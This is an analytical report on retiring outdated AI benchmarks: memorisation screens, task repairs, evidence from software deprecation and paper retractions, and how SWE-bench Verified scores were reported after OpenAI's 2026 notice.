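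Readers, too, use scores as well as rankings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* ranked four models on SWE-bench Pro and gave their scores to a tenth of a point. In the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter converted Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified into an estimate that the model could complete 34-hour tasks half the time, up from 6 hours for its predecessor. The commenter distrusted the method because nobody knew the benchmark's true ceiling. A few faulty tasks or leaked answers could move such an estimate by many hours without changing any model's rank.

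### Small models and minimum checks

A benchmark that is too easy for the leading models may still suit the rest, which are the majority. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses questions whose difficulty corresponded to scores between 46.9% and 74.6% in a pool of models fixed on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models with results had scored above that range, the best at 91.6%, but the median was 45.4%, just below it.

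The makers distinguish how long a benchmark can separate models from how long its difficulty matches the leading ones. Their benchmark's difficulty stopped matching the leading models within about seven weeks, but the period in which it could separate models had hardly begun. Even among models that wrote their answers in the required format, scores spanned 66 points.

An old benchmark helps a company choose a cheap model for a narrow job, or a researcher compare versions of a model still in training. It also suits developers with smaller budgets. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment* found that Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, which the leading developers had stopped reporting. These uses are legitimate, but they can mislead if a results table has no current scores for the leading models. A reader may then compare a new small model with the best scores of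 2024 and think it is closer to the leading models than it is.

Old tests can also serve as a minimum check. If a new model scores 70% on school mathematics, something is probably wrong, perhaps in its training or in the evaluation harness. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* documents errors in the answer keys of tests that look almost solved, as well as questions that models still get wrong. Epoch AI sees some value in such questions for deflating claims that AI is infallible, but suspects their practical relevance is limited. Failing the check is more informative than passing it, because a model can pass a leaked test from memory.

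Labeling an old benchmark as deprecated only for ranking leading models would still allow all of these uses, while deleting it would make them harder.

### Screening for memorised answers

Even when a benchmark is contaminated, which looks like the best reason to retire it, a developer may be able to find the affected tasks and remove them from the score. Anthropic did this for three versions of SWE-bench in the Mythos Preview system card. It had tried to remove the benchmarks' contents from the training data but still saw signs of memorisation. In one case, the model built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official solution and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

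The screen works as follows:

1. A Claude model compares each piece of submitted code with the official solution and estimates the probability of memorisation, from 0 to 1. It looks for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and it ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A simpler program looks for comments copied from the official solution.
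3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models under comparison, Anthropic marks the task as possibly memorised.
4. Anthropic removes the marked tasks for all the models and recalculates their scores.

The result depends on how high a probability counts as memorisation, so Anthropic repeated the calculation across the whole range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual version, so Mythos Preview still led by at least 6 points on each.

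This is good evidence that memorisation does not explain most of the improvement, but it is less reassuring about the scores themselves. As Anthropic added the flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's success rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. The chart also covers only Anthropic's own models, because the screen requires the code each model wrote, so there is no adjusted figure for Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear in the same card's results table. Both checks may also miss a model that remembers a solution but writes it differently.

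An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, found that the model was strongest on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead of the trend, compared with a month or two on many other high-quality benchmarks. Memorisation would produce that pattern, but so would particular skill at programming.

Anthropic used another method for CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers. Most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the training data. Staff altered 100 questions to change the correct answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered versions, so the leak had probably not helped much. The new questions may have been slightly easier, but this method has the advantage of also working on other companies' models.

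Developers do not always publish this much with a launch. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 says in a footnote that the screens flagged "a subset of problems" in the SWE-bench tests and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. The footnote does not identify the problems or give their number or an adjusted score. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic still advertised 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and concludes that the lead is not real. That conclusion is too strong, because the lead may be real even though readers can't check it.

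The missing numbers could change which model ranks higher. As a rough calculation, suppose the screen flagged 15% of SWE-bench Pro, the top of the range for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 had solved every flagged task. Its score on the remaining tasks would be (64.3 − 15) ÷ 85, or 58.0%, slightly below GPT-5.5's score on the full test. This is the worst case for Opus 4.7, and removing the same tasks would change GPT-5.5's score too. According to the blog post, OpenAI had not said whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs of memorisation. If both companies published the flagged tasks and their results on each one, anyone could do the calculation properly.

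Even a fully published screen would address only one defect. Anthropic's screen compares a model's code with the official solution but does not check whether the tests are fair, so it could not have found the broken tasks that OpenAI later reported in SWE-bench Pro.

### Repairing the tasks instead

Another remedy for faulty tasks is to correct them and publish a new version. Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer, is a recent example. Some tasks in version 2.0 were ambiguous or gave the model too few computing resources, and the maintainers were correcting them for version 2.1 when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The model scored 82% on version 2.0, and 92.1% with the corrections available at the time and a time limit about four times as long. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tested in a different harness, rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

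The order of the two models stayed the same, but the repair and the longer time limit together added 10 points to one score and 7 to the other. Anthropic made both changes at once, so these figures don't show how much the repair contributed. Without the version number and the time limit, a reader who saw 82% in one document and 92.1% in another could mistake the difference for progress.

Repairing a benchmark creates work for anyone who publishes comparisons. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* warns of "stale baselines", old scores that stay in a table after the benchmark or its software has changed. It also notes that some developers delete test cases they consider unfair, which may favour their own model. Anthropic kept its baselines current in the Opus 4.7 announcement. It updated the older Opus 4.6's score on the MCP-Atlas test after Scale AI revised the grading. It also raised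 that model's score on CyberGym, a security test, from 66.6 to 73.8 after changing its own harness settings, even though this made the new model look less impressive.

Faults in benchmarks are becoming easier to find. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated audit of benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model reports, along with a sample of benchmarks from the NeurIPS conference. Starting with the benchmarks that developers cite is sensible because repairs to them affect the most readers.

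Repair works best when the faults are few and somebody still maintains the benchmark. It doesn't help when a sound test has become too easy, and replacing leaked questions helps only until the new ones leak. A repaired benchmark may soon need more repairs, as SWE-bench Verified did. Unless the maintainers mark the old version as superseded, some testers will keep downloading it and publishing scores under the same name.

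## Whether notices change behaviour: evidence from software, datasets and retracted papers

The three views on outdated benchmarks differ first on whether a notice changes what people cite. Evidence from AI benchmarks is scarce, but researchers have measured how people respond to comparable notices about software, datasets and scientific papers. The results range from programmers leaving 88% of deprecated calls in place to citations of retracted papers falling by about two-thirds.

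### Programmers and deprecated functions

Robbes, Lungu and Röthlisberger (2012), in *How Do Developers React to API Deprecation?*, followed about 2,600 projects in the programming language Smalltalk over seven years. Developers had deprecated 577 functions, and a program that called one of them produced a warning when it ran. Only 80 of the deprecations, or 14%, led to changes in another project. Robbes and colleagues concluded from the cases they looked at that most of the other functions had no users outside the project that deprecated them, so the low percentage doesn't mean that users ignored the rest of the deprecations.

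For the deprecations that led to changes, Robbes and colleagues calculated what share of the affected projects stopped using the old item. The median was 20%. Many of the other projects were no longer in development, and the median rose to 40% when those with little or no later activity were excluded. It reached 66% when the researchers also excluded projects that had only added more uses of the deprecated item, which they assumed were deliberately staying with an old version. That last exclusion is unhelpful for judging whether notices work, because it removes the projects that most plainly disregarded them. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the calculation left out deprecations that had outside users but produced no reaction.

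Half of the deprecations that had an effect got their first reaction within two weeks, but a quarter took 84 days or more. Once a project began to adapt, it usually finished the same day. The delay therefore seems to come more from noticing the change or deciding to act than from the work itself.

Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2017), in *On the reaction to deprecation of clients*, repeated the study with 25,357 projects that used at least one of five popular Java libraries. Most of these projects never called a deprecated function. Others never upgraded the library, so they had little reason to act. The table covers the projects that upgraded and were then using a deprecated function. It omits the fifth library, Guice, whose maintainers tended to remove functions without deprecating them first.

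| Library | Users that ever upgraded | Affected upgraders that reacted | Number that reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMock | 10% | 71% | 17 |
| Guava | 20% | 65% | 161 |
| Hibernate | 41% | 31% | 40 |
| Spring | 74% | 32% | 10 |

The percentages for EasyMock and Spring are based on only about 24 and 31 projects. Across all four libraries, just over half of the projects (roughly 230 of 430) reacted, but far fewer fixed every deprecated call (16% to 22%, depending on the library). The typical reaction came on the day of the upgrade for three libraries and after 25 days for EasyMock. But between 95% and 100% of affected projects also added new calls to functions that the maintainers had already deprecated.

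In *To react, or not to react* (2019), Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli widened their search to 50 libraries and 297,254 projects, and found 165,216 deprecated calls in 9,317 projects. Programmers left 88% of the calls alone and replaced 9% with functions from another library. They adopted the maintainers' recommended replacement in only 36 cases. For 55% of the calls left alone, nobody had edited the file since, so the programmers may not have seen a warning.

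The 2019 result looks much worse than the 2017 one partly because the 2017 study counted projects and the 2019 study counted individual calls. If a project fixed one of its ten deprecated calls, the 2017 study counted the project as having reacted, while the 2019 study counted nine calls without a reaction.

Sawant and colleagues also surveyed 79 programmers, and 69% said they always switched to the recommended replacement. These programmers did not own the projects in the dataset, and most worked in industry, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap between the survey answers and the behaviour in the dataset. People seem to overstate how well they respond to deprecation. A survey asking AI developers whether they would respect a notice about a benchmark would deserve the same suspicion. The programmers were more candid about their reasons for doing nothing. About 53%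 said they had lacked a suitable replacement, and 49% said the work was expensive and slow.

### Notices that users never see

Maintainers can also deprecate whole packages of code that other programmers use. On npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, users see the maintainer's message when they install a deprecated release. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that Cogo and colleagues found that 27% of the packages that use others depended directly on at least one deprecated release. The share rose to 54% when they included indirect dependence, where a package uses another package that depends on the deprecated release. These figures don't measure how many users switched after a notice, or how quickly. Some users had no replacement release to switch to, because 31% of the packages with a deprecated release didn't offer one.

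In a survey for *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024), two-thirds of the people who used deprecated Python packages didn't know the packages were deprecated, probably because they rarely checked whether anyone still maintained them. Only 8.7% of the 9,173 deprecated packages in the study listed an alternative.

Maintainers often fail to issue a notice. More than half of the developers of inactive Python packages who answered the survey acknowledged that their packages were deprecated, but only about 1% of all inactive packages had an announcement or an archived repository. Benchmark creators who have moved on to other work are likely to do the same, which supports the proposal to let third parties issue notices.

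### What a removal date adds

A removal date should make a notice more effective because it makes inaction costly. Suppose that rewriting the code costs *r*, that a sudden breakage would cost *b*, and that *p* is the chance that the function will disappear from a version the project uses. Rewriting early is worthwhile if

p × b > r

If the maintainers have never removed anything, *p* is close to zero, and a programmer can reasonably ignore the warning. Java was in this position before its 2017 reform. Announcing a removal date brings *p* close to 1 for a project that keeps upgrading, but *p* remains zero for a project that stays on an old version.

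The argument that programmers act on deprecation notices when maintainers have a record of removing functions is stronger than the evidence for it. Sawant and colleagues sorted their 50 libraries by how often the maintainers removed deprecated functions. Seven libraries regularly removed most of their deprecated functions, but for four of the seven, including Spring and Hibernate, users did nothing in more than 80% of cases. For two libraries that hardly ever removed anything, users replaced deprecated calls in more than half of cases. The comparison shows no sign that a record of removals makes programmers act, though the libraries differ in many other ways and it concerns maintainers' habits rather than announced removal dates.

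Sawant and colleagues think this is because few projects upgrade, so removal seldom affects them. In the 2019 data, no library had more than 13% of its users upgrade. This is hard to reconcile with the 74% the same researchers reported for Spring two years earlier, so the true share is uncertain. Still, 69% of the programmers surveyed said they upgraded only occasionally or never.

Removing a deprecated feature stops everyone who upgrades from using it, including people who never read the notice. *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry* (2022) examines a measure between notice and removal, used in the programming language Rust. A maintainer can "yank" a release from the registry, which prevents new projects from selecting it but lets existing projects that have recorded that exact version keep using it. Closing a benchmark to new submissions while keeping its old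 results on a leaderboard would be similar.

The decline of TLS 1.0 and 1.1, old versions of the web's encryption protocol, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a notice from other causes. The IETF advised against using them in 2015 and banned them in 2021. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop both versions in the first half of 2020. Google said at the time that only about 0.5% of secure connections from Chrome still used either one. Almost all of Chrome's secure traffic had therefore moved to newer versions before any of the four browsers dropped the old ones, and more than two years before the formal ban.

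Most of the shift probably happened automatically. Two computers that connect over TLS normally choose the newest version they both support, so each routine software update moved some traffic without anyone reading a notice. Blocking the old versions mattered for the rest. When Mozilla switched them off in Firefox in March 2020, it soon restored them temporarily because some government websites with information about COVID-19 still needed them. Those sites' operators had not acted on five years of advice or on more than a year's warning from the browser makers. Benchmarks have no such automatic switch, since somebody has to decide which scores to quote in each new report.

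### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happened after the creators of two image datasets took them offline in April 2019, following criticism of how they had gathered the images. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained photographs for face recognition, and DukeMTMC, from Duke University, contained video for tracking people across cameras.

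Peng and colleagues gathered papers that cited the collections or their derivatives, and read a 20% sample to see which had used the data. Among papers published in 2020, the sample contained 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, which scales up to roughly 365 and 270 uses in the year after withdrawal. They treat their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. Some of the 2020 papers must have reported work that began before the withdrawal, so the figures overstate how many researchers chose the data afterwards.

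MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two public archives, and five derived datasets contained its original images. Researchers mostly used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC through such derivatives. DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version of DukeMTMC for recognising the same person in different pictures, was much more popular than the original. Benchmarks have derivatives too, and someone who downloads SWE-bench Lite would not see a label on the original SWE-bench.

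The creators also told users very little about the removals. The MS-Celeb-1M website showed only filler text, and the DukeMTMC address returned an error. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken the data down "because the research challenge is over", which made the removal sound routine. One of DukeMTMC's creators publicly apologised for breaking research-ethics rules, but the explanation did not appear in any official channel. Peng and colleagues believe this left users unsure whether they should stop using the datasets. The two cases are therefore good evidence that deleting a dataset without explanation does not end its use, but they are weak evidence of what a clear notice would have achieved.

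A later count found fewer uses of MS-Celeb-1M, but different search methods could account for the whole difference. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that were using the dataset in December 2022, and compared this with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the earlier 21 were collections of models already trained on the data. The later researchers also searched by the dataset's name, first on GitHub, where they found no machine learning systems that used it, and then through Google.

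### Why retraction works and most citations still omit it

Retraction is the most formal notice in science. A journal announces that a published paper is unreliable, and usually leaves it online with a mark. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, studied biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 and found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived" fall in citations. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, the study compared 677 retracted papers with the papers published just before and after each one. Relative to these controls, annual citations fell by 65% after retraction. The drop was 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

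An earlier study by Neale and colleagues had found no significant difference in citations between retracted papers and controls. In a comment under the blog post, apparently by Furman, the commenter explains why both results can be right. Papers that are later retracted tend to attract more citations than controls at first. Suppose a paper gets 20 citations a year before its retraction and 7 afterwards, while its control gets 7 throughout. Comparing only the later years would show no difference, although the retracted paper has lost 65% of its citations. Furman and his co-authors compared each paper with its own earlier rate, which is the better method here, but some of the decline they attributed to retraction may be the drop that follows any early burst of attention.

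In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) started from 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They used the full text of open-access articles to find 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction. To find acknowledgements, they searched near each citation for words such as "retracted" and looked for the retraction notice in the reference list, then checked the results by hand. They may have missed a few that were worded differently, but most of the earlier studies they list also found shares below 8%.

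Furman and colleagues measured how many citations a paper loses after retraction, and Hsiao and Schneider measured how many of the remaining citations mention the retraction, so the findings are compatible. If a paper would have received 100 citations without a retraction and loses 65 of them, 35 remain. At Hsiao and Schneider's rate of 5.4%, about two of those mention the retraction and the other 33 do not. The samples cover different years and the units differ slightly, so this is only a rough estimate.

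Evidence from retracted papers suggests that people who learn of a retraction mostly stop citing the paper, and that those who still cite it mostly haven't heard. They may not have heard because, as Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, many websites do not mark retracted papers, researchers keep old copies in personal libraries, and publishers often fail to check reference lists. Hsiao and Schneider found that the remaining citations appeared in much the same parts of articles as before, with a slight shift towards introductions and conclusions.

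Publicity makes a large difference to whether citations acknowledge a retraction. The best-known retracted paper is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in *The Lancet*, which linked a childhood vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it partly in 2004 and fully in 2010. According to a study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, 38% of citations acknowledged the retraction between 2005 and 2010, and 72% did so between 2011 and 2018. The full retraction was clearer than the partial one, but it also received worldwide news coverage, so the wording of the notice cannot explain all of the increase.

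### How far these results apply to benchmark scores

The software studies probably exaggerate how passive AI developers would be. Leaving a deprecated call in working code saves a programmer some work and carries little risk, whereas an AI developer can omit an old score from a new announcement without rewriting anything. Programmers writing new code are a better comparison, because every model report is new. But in the 2017 study, nearly all the projects that were using a deprecated function after upgrading a library also added new calls to deprecated functions.

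The retraction studies err in the opposite direction. A biologist who needs a reference for a background sentence can usually switch to another paper and lose nothing, but a developer whose model leads on a retired benchmark would lose a selling point by no longer quoting its score. In the earlier model of two competing developers, the advantage *g* from quoting is close to zero for the biologist and may be large for the developer. A notice strong enough to remove two-thirds of the citations to a retracted paper could therefore fail to stop the developer that most wants to quote the benchmark score.

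People go on citing retracted papers mainly because they don't know about the retraction, but ignorance is also unlikely to explain why a leading AI developer cites a deprecated benchmark. Its staff run these tests as part of their job and will almost certainly have read a prominent notice about one of them. If the company quotes the score anyway, a more visible label won't stop it, although it may make the choice more embarrassing. Journalists, analysts, customers and small developers are more likely, like the biologists, to be unaware of the notice, so a label on a ranking site or beside a score could prevent many uninformed citations.

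The reason for a notice also matters. A retraction marks a result as unreliable, whereas a score on a saturated benchmark may be accurate. There is some evidence that researchers respond to such differences. *Retractions*, a study of more than 1,100 retracted papers, found that earlier papers on related subjects lost 5–10% of their citations after a retraction, and lost more when the cause was fraud or misconduct than when it was an honest mistake. A notice about leaked answers should therefore have more effect than one about saturation, but it may also make people distrust sound benchmarks that resemble the leaked one.

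The closest precedent is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition test from 2007 that became a standard way to advertise commercial systems. In 2019, a disclaimer appeared on its website warning users not to conclude from the results that an algorithm was suitable for any commercial purpose, partly because the test had few images from some demographic groups. The disclaimer did not stop every company from quoting its score, as Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems advertised with their results on the test. They did not count how many companies had done this before 2019, so the disclaimer may have deterred others.

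A notice about an AI benchmark would therefore probably affect some groups more than others. Academics and independent testers would cite the benchmark much less, especially if its answers had leaked. Developers with unimpressive scores would drop it quickly, using the notice as an excuse, while those with leading scores would be the last to stop citing it. This is an inference from other fields and needs to be tested directly.

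### A study that would settle it

Model reports have dates and list the benchmarks they use, so researchers could count how often developers report a benchmark before and after a notice. A plain count would mislead, just as raw citation counts did for retracted papers. Notices tend to appear when a benchmark is popular and already close to its ceiling, and developers would soon have begun to drop it anyway. Each benchmark with a notice therefore needs a comparison benchmark of similar age, saturation and popularity that has none. If A is the share of reports that include the benchmark with the notice, and B is the share that include the comparison benchmark, the estimate is

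effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

For example, if A falls from 80% to 40% while B falls from 70% to 50%, the notice accounts for a drop of 20 percentage points, half of A's total drop.

Studying one notice could not reliably show whether it changed behaviour, because large developers publish too few reports. Akhtar and colleagues collected 61 reports from almost four years, or about 16 a year. With 16 reports before the notice and 16 after it, the margin of error on the estimate is about 49 percentage points in the worst case, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Pooling 12 notices would reduce the margin to about 14 points if the reports were independent, but the same few companies write most of them, so the real margin would be wider.

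The researchers should record whether a score appears, whether it is in a headline chart or an appendix, and whether it has a caveat. They should separately analyse the company that issued the notice, because it has an obvious reason to follow its own advice. They should also record whether each developer's model was ahead on the benchmark, since the views differ most about developers whose models were ahead.

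Randomised labels would give stronger evidence about everyone else. A ranking site or dataset host with a few hundred outdated benchmarks could label them in random order over a year. This would be fairer than leaving half of them unlabelled, because every user would eventually get the warning. The site should label related benchmarks, such as the versions of SWE-bench, at the same time, so that a label on one does not affect the use of another that is still unlabelled. Some labels could give only a status and others a reason and a successor. The site would then compare downloads, new scores and mentions in later papers for benchmarks with and without labels.

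A smaller experiment could measure *c*, the credibility a developer loses by quoting a discredited score. Researchers would show software buyers the same launch announcement with and without a note about the benchmark's status, and ask how much they trusted the company and which model they would choose. If the note made no difference to buyers, developers would have little reason to worry about it.

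The results could favour any of the three views. If developers dropped benchmarks with notices no faster than they dropped the comparison benchmarks, notices would add little to the decline in use that supporters of old benchmarks say happens naturally. If independent testers responded to notices but developers with leading scores did not, the case for binding rules on developers' announcements would be much stronger. If both groups responded, a label would probably be enough.

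## What happened to SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI's notice

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop reporting scores on it. Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, kept reporting them for five months, while they were still good publicity. Its September system card left the benchmark out, but by then its models were scoring about 96% and had little room to improve. This saturation is enough to explain the omission.

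### OpenAI's case against the benchmark

In SWE-bench Verified, as in the original SWE-bench, a model must fix real bugs in open-source Python projects, and two sets of hidden tests check its work. One set failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. The other set passed both before and after, so a failure there means the model has broken something else.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 programmers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people rating each task for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious fault, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI warned at the time that internet text used to train models probably included the tasks, because they come from public projects.

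Eighteen months later, progress seemed to have stalled. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

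- **Narrow tests (49 tasks):** the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the project Pylint, they call a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- **Wide tests (26 tasks):** the tests check for more than the description asks. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one fault, but the tests also cover two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.
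- **Other flaws (7 tasks).**

OpenAI also tested whether models had memorised the solutions. It used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 was given the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns per task to try different questions. A second model graded how much each answer revealed. In the most serious cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away.

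All three models could reproduce task details they should not have known. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method the developers had changed for another task and quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

These examples are good evidence that the three models were trained on some of the tasks or solutions. They are much weaker evidence of how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI published selected cases and no overall rate. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django introduced this setting in about version 4.1. That fact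 could have come from Django's public release notes, so removing benchmark files from the training data would not have prevented this.

OpenAI concluded that higher SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and said it had stopped reporting them. It had already been reporting SWE-bench Pro results for some months, so it had largely made the change before the notice.

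### Who went on reporting the score

The table tracks SWE-bench Verified across Anthropic's releases, with one model each from Google and OpenAI for comparison. The Google and OpenAI entries come from the results table in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which takes competitors' figures from those companies' system cards or from leaderboards. The Opus 4.7 score comes from Noqta, a technology website, and the position of the Opus 4.8 score comes from a copy of Anthropic's table on jc-aiwiki.

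| Release | Date | SWE-bench Verified | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | System card |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 80.6% | Reprinted in Anthropic's table |
| **OpenAI's notice** | **23 February 2026** | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | System card, with an analysis of memorisation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 87.6% | Launch announcement, with a footnote on memorisation |
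| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None | A dash in Anthropic's table |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between mid-April and early June 2026 | 88.6% | First row of the summary table |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 95.0% | Second row of the summary table |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 96.0% | Text of the system card only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None | Absent from the summary table and the SWE-bench section |
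| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | None | Absent from the product page |

Anthropic gave the score less prominence in stages before dropping it. SWE-bench Verified headed the summary table for Opus 4.8, but SWE-bench Pro had replaced it at the top by Fable 5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the score was no longer in the table and appeared only in a list of SWE-bench results on the next page. The text of the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, cites other coding tests but no version of SWE-bench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published 190 days after OpenAI's notice, omits the score, and its section on SWE-bench doesn't explain why.

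Anthropic reduced its warnings about the SWE-bench Verified score before it stopped reporting it. It had screened the Mythos Preview results for memorised solutions, and its card for Fable 5 referred readers to that analysis. The SWE-bench section of the Opus 5 card has no such reference. Both cards describe the benchmark as 500 problems, "each verified by human engineers as solvable". That accurately describes how OpenAI built the benchmark but omits the later finding that 82 of the problems were nearly or completely impossible. Neither section mentions that OpenAI had disowned the benchmark. A disclosure rule like SPEC's for retired hardware tests would have required Anthropic to add one sentence saying so.

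OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, as it said it would. Anthropic's June table lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and has a dash for SWE-bench Verified. For GPT-5.4, which came out ten days after the notice, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists 57.7% as the score that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Pro. Google's 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how Google responded, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out four days before the notice.

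The largest gap in this record is that it does not cover the launches of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 and Moonshot's Kimi, so it cannot show whether their developers kept advertising the score. Vals AI scored DeepSeek V4 at 77.4% and Qwen 3.7 Max at 68.8%, but these are its own measurements, not evidence of what the developers advertised. The evidence on how competitors responded therefore comes from one company. It is still useful evidence, because the developer with the best scores has the most to lose by no longer citing them.

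### What outsiders did with the number

Soon after the notice, some technology reporters led with a different benchmark. In November 2025, ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* had used the model's 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to present it as the new leader, and called the test one of the most rigorous of its kind. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*), both The Decoder and Noqta led with SWE-bench Pro, though Noqta still gave the SWE-bench Verified score second. Two articles are a small sample, and the reporters may have chosen SWE-bench Pro because it showed the larger gain, 10.9 points compared with 6.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

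Other writers still featured Opus 5's SWE-bench Verified score after Anthropic left it out of its own summary table without explaining why. *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (Polinder, 2026), an article on the website of the consultancy DataNorth, gave the 96.0% score in its opening sentence three days after the model's release.

Knowing about a notice may not stop people from citing the scores either. In its timeline of progress in AI coding, the website CodingFleet acknowledges that OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and had confirmed contamination. Yet it uses the benchmark to measure progress over the whole period, from 33.4% in March 2024 to 93.9% for Claude Fable 5, which it calls a "60.5-point leap". The endpoints are also unreliable, because OpenAI did not release the benchmark until August 2024, and 93.9% was Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 scored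 95.0%. The evidence on retracted papers suggests that people mostly cite them without knowing about the retraction, but this writer knew of the warning and used the scores anyway, probably because no other coding benchmark offered such a long series.

Independent testers stopped using the benchmark at different times. Vals AI continued to test new models for months, including Opus 5 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 0813. Its table contains 88 results and was last updated on 1 September, before Vals AI archived the benchmark. Epoch AI probably stopped testing the strongest models earlier. Its page for Opus 4.7 ranks the model 30th out of 240 overall but still shows its 83% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, even though newer models scored far higher in Vals AI's tests.

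### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified would be easy to work out. There were 362 tasks outside the audit, which o3 could solve consistently, and 56 audited tasks without a material flaw:

(362 + 56) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%

At first, the supposed limit of 418 tasks looked about right. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Then 16 models from eight developers exceeded the limit. Any model that passes more than 418 tasks must have passed some of the flawed ones, and the minimum number of flawed tasks it passed is its total minus 418.

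| Model, as tested by Vals AI | Score | Tasks passed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 413 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 482 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

Developers' own test conditions cannot explain these results, because Vals AI tested every model in the table with the same basic harness, in which the only tool was a command line. Vals AI's scores for the three Claude models are within a point of Anthropic's own.

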